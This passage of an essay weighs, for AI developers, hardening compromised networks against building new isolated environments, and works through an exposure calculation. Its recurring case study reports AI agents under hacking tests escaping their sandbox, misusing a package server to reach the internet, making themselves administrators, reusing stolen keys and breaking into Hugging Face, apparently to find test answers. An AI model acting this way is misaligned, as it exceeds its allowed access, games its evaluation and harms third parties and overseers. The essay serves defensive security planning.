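The enclave is the most attractive compromise if weights matter most. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, disputed that premise in *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness. He argued that developers need to protect their research ideas years before weights need the same protection, and that stolen ideas could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. But he also estimated that only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any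 one breakthrough. If so, the developer could move those people and their work into a somewhat larger enclave and leave everyone else where they are.

An environment can be new without being isolated, such as one with fresh laptops, accounts and servers but an ordinary internet connection. An air-gapped network full of old servers is isolated but not new. Most published estimates are for isolation at SL5. Thiergart said in 2025 that the infrastructure work needed to happen within one to two years. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, said in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that SL5 might take five years of research and development, and guessed that it would cost about a third of a company's budget. An environment that is only new should be quicker and cheaper to build, though nobody seems to have published an estimate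 for one.

### The case for building anew

The best reason to build a new environment is that the company may never find every foothold an intruder has in the old one. Some people think AI developers should assume they have already been breached. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that all the American AI labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research every night. Ladish expected that states had already stolen weights or other important secrets. Neither offered evidence about a particular company. Ladish's general reason for suspicion was that most of the targets on leaked NSA lists never appear in public reports of break-ins.

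Perry and colleagues consider a smaller version of the choice, in which a team has found malware on three machines and can either delete it or reinstall the machines. Though deleting is tempting if the machines are hard to rebuild, they usually recommend reinstalling, because the intruder may have installed several kinds of malware and the team may know about only one.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made this choice on a larger scale in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the answers to the test. According to Rob T. Lee, then head of research at the security training organisation SANS, the intrusion lasted about four days and left more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents had also scattered test code that responders couldn't tell from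 real rootkits, malware that hides from the operating system. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, drew the same lesson in a briefing with contributions from more than 50 security executives. It prefers rebuilding from known-good images to reconstructing what an AI agent might have done, and advises companies to test this kind of recovery beforehand. Lee co-wrote the briefing, so his support for it isn't independent. Still, the reasoning is sound, because searching is a poor way to clean a network when investigators can't recognise what they are looking for.

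This isn't quite an example of a new environment, though, because Hugging Face kept the other two thirds of its infrastructure. It also had container images it could trust. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had checked those images and its published packages and found them clean. A developer whose intruder has been inside for a year may have no images it can trust.

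The size and age of existing systems are a second reason to build a new environment. Nevo notes that leading AI developers can have up to billions of lines of code. Nobody can fully understand a system of that size, and Thiergart argues that every extra piece gives attackers another target, so SL5 requires radically simpler systems. Starting again forces staff to justify each thing they bring over. During its migration, Google found services still running that it had supposedly shut down, and a developer moving to a new environment would leave such services behind.

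A company can also simplify the network it has. Google says its first lesson from using AI to find flaws in its software was to reduce how much was exposed to attack. But removing an old service from a working network means persuading the people who still depend on it to give it up. Leaving the service out of a new network is easier, though those people may later ask for it back.

### A rebuilt server that let the agents back in

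OpenAI's side of the same incident shows how a rebuild can fail. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how agents misused Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to the tests. The agents used it to exchange messages and to reach the internet, which the tests were supposed to prevent.

1. On 4 July the server stopped working after sustained activity by the agents. The next day, staff who were restoring it noticed something unusual and opened a security incident.
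2. Early on 6 July they brought a rebuilt server online. They had removed some shared credentials and blocked the route by which agents had made themselves administrators.
3. Less than two days later, agents reached the internet through the new server. They began breaking into Hugging Face that week.
4. On 13 July agents used another unknown flaw in the server to steal the key that signed administrators' login tokens.
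5. On 19 July agents running a different model found key material from the earlier attack in a part of the server that anyone could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again.

Nothing suggests that an infected import caused the first failure. The rebuilt server ran the same kind of software, with flaws nobody had yet found, and OpenAI connected it to the same agents. By the last step the agents didn't need malware on the server, because they could get back in with the leftover key.

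This case is unusual because OpenAI was running the intruders itself and didn't yet know what they were doing. It also rebuilt only one server. But the same thing could happen to a larger rebuild if the company copies the old design without understanding how the intruder got in.

After discovering the full extent of the incident, OpenAI wiped the machines it knew were compromised and began completely rebuilding the affected cluster, including its database and storage. It also hardened its other research infrastructure by restricting outgoing connections, running risky code in virtual machines and adding a second, independent layer of network controls. OpenAI's report doesn't describe moving the company's staff to a new environment.

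### The case against, and some replies

The most serious objection to building a new environment is delay, because every model the company trains in the old network stays at risk until the move. The company can reduce that risk by hardening the old network during the build, and the example below suggests that this is worth doing even if it slows the build considerably.

New systems also bring new mistakes. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 essay by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, points out that heavily used software tends to have fewer undiscovered flaws. A developer that replaces popular public tools with its own may therefore be easier to attack at first. Perry and colleagues warn that a team adopting new tools during a recovery may have to start with a rough configuration and improve it later. These are good reasons to build the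 new environment from familiar software, and to use less of it, but not to keep old machines.

Staff may also work around an environment that makes their jobs too hard. The Apollo researcher predicts that if a security team announced that its SL5 system was finished, the system would soon collapse under requests from people who can't do anything useful with it. Researchers would wait for approval before running experiments and would have fewer colleagues to discuss them with. The researcher argues that safety research could suffer even more than other research, because much of it requires wide access to the most capable models, but still thinks companies should accept this harm to research.

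Thiergart is less willing to accept all of it. She said that dividing information as strictly as US government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

Some people already write software on isolated networks. One developer did so for about six years and describes keeping secrets on such a network in the Israeli military. The developer calls the work annoying but feasible and wants AI companies to start early. Companies that do can allow working from home at first and look for a safer arrangement later, whereas in an emergency the security team would probably just ban it. This is one person's experience, from an organisation that could punish people for leaks, but it is more direct evidence than most of the debate offers.

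*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short post addressed to chief information security officers, suggests preparations that barely interrupt anyone:

- Install extra network cables in the building and leave them unused.
- With employees' consent, record which websites they need and find replacements, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia.
- Let engineers try an early version of a secure way to use model weights, then let them return to the old way while the security team fixes what they disliked.

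These steps would shorten a later build, so they make sense even for a developer that has decided only to harden for now. Aschenbrenner makes the related argument that strict security will slow research much more if a company has to introduce it all at once.

Careful planning cannot rule out compromised parts in a new data centre. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a data centre built with parts from existing supply chains could contain Chinese implants, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years. It still concludes that the project should go ahead with precautions. The old data centre contains parts from the same supply chains, so this risk reduces the benefit of rebuilding but is not a reason to prefer hardening.

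The last objection is that the intruder may already have copied the weights. Neither rebuilding nor hardening can undo that. But the next model may be much more valuable, and the intruder doesn't have it yet. A developer should therefore try to finish its enclave before the next important training run, rather than hurry to move old models that have probably already been stolen.

### An illustrative calculation

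This example uses invented numbers to show how the choice depends on a few quantities that a developer could try to estimate for itself.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that an intruder is inside, and that an intruder has five footholds. Hardening takes three months and finds each foothold with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It evicts the intruder only if it finds all five:

- Chance of finding all five: 0.8⁵ = 0.328
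- Chance of missing at least one: 1 − 0.328 = 0.672
- Chance that an intruder remains: 0.3 × 0.672 = 0.202, or about 20%

A new environment takes 18 months and needs ten imports. If there is an intruder, each import is infected with probability 0.02:

- Chance that all ten are clean: 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817
- Chance that at least one is infected: 1 − 0.817 = 0.183
- Chance that an intruder gets in with the imports: 0.3 × 0.183 = 0.055, or about 5.5%

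The new environment ends up much safer, but the company spends 18 months in the old one first. One way to compare the two is to count expected months of exposure, which means multiplying each month by the chance that an intruder is present. Over *T* months, with *T* at least 18:

- Hardening alone: 0.3 × 3 + 0.202 × (*T* − 3)
- Building alone: 0.3 × 18 + 0.055 × (*T* − 18)
- Hardening while building: 0.3 × 3 + 0.202 × 15 + 0.055 × (*T* − 18)

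Hardening alone and building alone have equal total exposure when 0.29 + 0.202*T* = 4.41 + 0.055*T*, which gives *T* ≈ 28 months. Building alone has more total exposure before that point and less after it.

| Expected months of exposure after | Hardening alone | Building alone | Hardening while building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 years | 5.1 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 3 years | 7.6 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
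| 5 years | 12.4 | 7.7 | 6.2 |

Hardening while building is better than building alone from the moment the hardening finishes, and it stays about 1.5 months ahead once the new environment opens. This assumes that hardening doesn't take engineers away from the build. If it does, the advantage disappears once the new environment is delayed by ten months. The calculation also assumes the imports are just as risky after hardening as before, which is probably too pessimistic.

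The 30% chance of an intruder doesn't affect the 28 months, because it multiplies both sides of the equation, but it does affect whether building is worth the money. Over five years, building alone saves 4.7 expected months of exposure compared with hardening alone. If the chance were 10%, it would save only 1.6.

### Changing the assumptions

Footholds and imports are unlikely to be independent in practice. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

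| What changes | Left after hardening | Left after building | Building alone overtakes hardening alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20% | 5.5% | 28 months |
| The build takes 12 months | 20% | 5.5% | 18 months |
| The build takes 36 months | 20% | 5.5% | 58 months |
| Investigators find all five footholds or none | 6% | 5.5% | About 60 years |
| Half of intruders are careless and half are skilled | 14% | 5% | 46 months |
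| A 20% chance that an intruder has recruited an employee who moves too | 22% | 10% | 28 months |
| An enclave takes 9 months and needs five imports | 20% | 3% | 12 months |

Each extra month of building delays the crossover by about 1.7 months. Large computing projects often slip, and one that slips from 18 months to three years takes almost five years to reach the crossover.

In the row where investigators find either all the footholds or none, the chance of finding them all is still 0.8. This might describe an intruder who used the same malware everywhere, so that investigators who recognise it once can find the rest. Hardening then works nearly as well as building, so the year and a half of work spent on building adds almost no benefit.

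The row with two kinds of intruder is more realistic. Investigators find every foothold of a careless intruder, who infects no imports. A skilled intruder infects each import with probability 0.04, and investigators find each of the intruder's footholds with probability 0.6. The averages are the same as before, but hardening looks better because it fails mostly against skilled intruders. A developer worried about a foreign intelligence service should use the results for skilled intruders, against whom building a new environment does better.

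A recruited employee makes both courses less safe without changing the crossover, because she has her access under either one.

The enclave does best because it is quicker to build and needs fewer imports. But its figures apply only to the model weights, and an intruder could still read the research discussions on the office network.

A second search could matter more than any of these changes. Suppose the company spends another three months looking for footholds, and again finds each remaining one with probability 0.8. Across both searches, it would have a 0.96 chance of finding any given foothold and a 0.96⁵ = 0.815 chance of finding all five, and the chance that an intruder remains would fall to 5.5%. After six months, the company would be as safe as a new environment would make it after 18 months.

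In reality the second search would do worse, because investigators tend to miss the same things for the same reasons, and an intruder who notices the first search can add footholds. A developer could test its hardening by hiring a second team that uses different tools and doesn't know what the first one found. If the second team finds little that is new, hardening is probably working. If it keeps finding footholds that the first team missed, the company has a good reason to build a new environment, and evidence to show its board.

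The example covers only the original intruder. Over several years new ones will try to get in, and how well either network resists them depends on its design. Zero trust helps with this, whichever network the company uses.

### AI agents as staff and as intruders

AI writes a large share of the code at some technology companies. In 2025 Nevo reported that Google and Microsoft put the share at up to 30%, and that an Anthropic developer gave a much higher figure for some projects. The share has probably risen since. Agents that do this much work need access to repositories and computing clusters, so a new environment has to import them too, almost from the start. An intruder who has altered an agent's instructions or tools could use the agent to change code in the new environment, and OpenAI's incident shows that an agent can misuse its access without an intruder.

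Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* (2025) distinguishes two ways of using such agents. Agents that only submit jobs to a cluster, as human researchers do, can already be dangerous. If they also rewrite the cluster's scheduler, operating systems and network software, they create many new places where a flaw or a back door could hide. Redwood Research, which works on the risk that AI systems deliberately act against their developers, reports that employees of AI companies often propose rewriting everything to improve security.

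Having AI agents build the new network could greatly shorten the work for a developer in a hurry to leave its old one, but people would have to trust a lot of security software that few of them had read. It seems safer to let agents move ordinary applications and to keep the login system, the build system and the network controls small enough for people to review.

Agents could also make strict security less burdensome. Redwood Research suggests that they could tolerate detailed permissions that would exasperate a human researcher. But it also expects pressure to have agents share computers, which would be more efficient but would remove some of the separation that keeps one agent from affecting another.

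### Faster attacks and cheaper repairs

OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one compromised program at Hugging Face to administrative access across several clusters. A CyberScoop commentary argued that none of the steps was new and that only the speed and the number of attempts had changed. A team that cleans machines one at a time over several weeks gives an intruder this fast many chances to return, so hardening should end in a single coordinated eviction. Speed is also a reason not to leave an old network lightly defended during a long build.

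Defenders have some of the same tools. In an August 2026 open letter reported in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories wrote that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses "that have accumulated for years". Google's *Combating AI-driven threats* describes using AI to strengthen the company's existing software while changing how it develops new software. Nevo wants the US defence research agency DARPA to develop ways to rewrite old programs so that they keep their functions but lose their insecure parts.

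All of this weakens the argument that old systems are beyond repair. However, repairing a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. A stolen key still works on a fully patched server, as the agents showed on 19 July. AI would help more to remove intruders if it could find their footholds, for example by searching years of logs and code changes for things that don't belong. Hugging Face said it had used AI for most of its analysis of an intrusion into its own systems, though that intrusion was days old and unusually noisy.

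In the illustrative calculation, raising the chance of finding each foothold from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the risk left after hardening from 20% to 12% and delays the crossover from 28 months to 57. If AI also halved the build time to nine months, the crossover would fall to about 25 months. AI could therefore greatly improve both options and still leave the choice between them roughly the same.

### Replacing cryptography early

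In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would replace some of their cryptography early. AI models have begun to help researchers find weaknesses in cryptography. In July of that year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a shortened version of a widely used cipher. The attacks did not affect systems in use.

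A developer that builds a new environment still has to harden the old one with this replacement. If the build takes 18 months, the old network needs the new cryptography in the meantime. The new environment should use it from the first day so that the developer doesn't have to repeat the replacement there.

Replacing its cryptography could also help a company evict an intruder. The company has to find out where it uses keys and certificates and issue new ones, which gives it a chance to cancel any the intruder has copied and discover some that nobody remembered. But new keys, like new passwords, are no use if the intruder can read them as they arrive, so the company should first clean the servers that create and distribute them.
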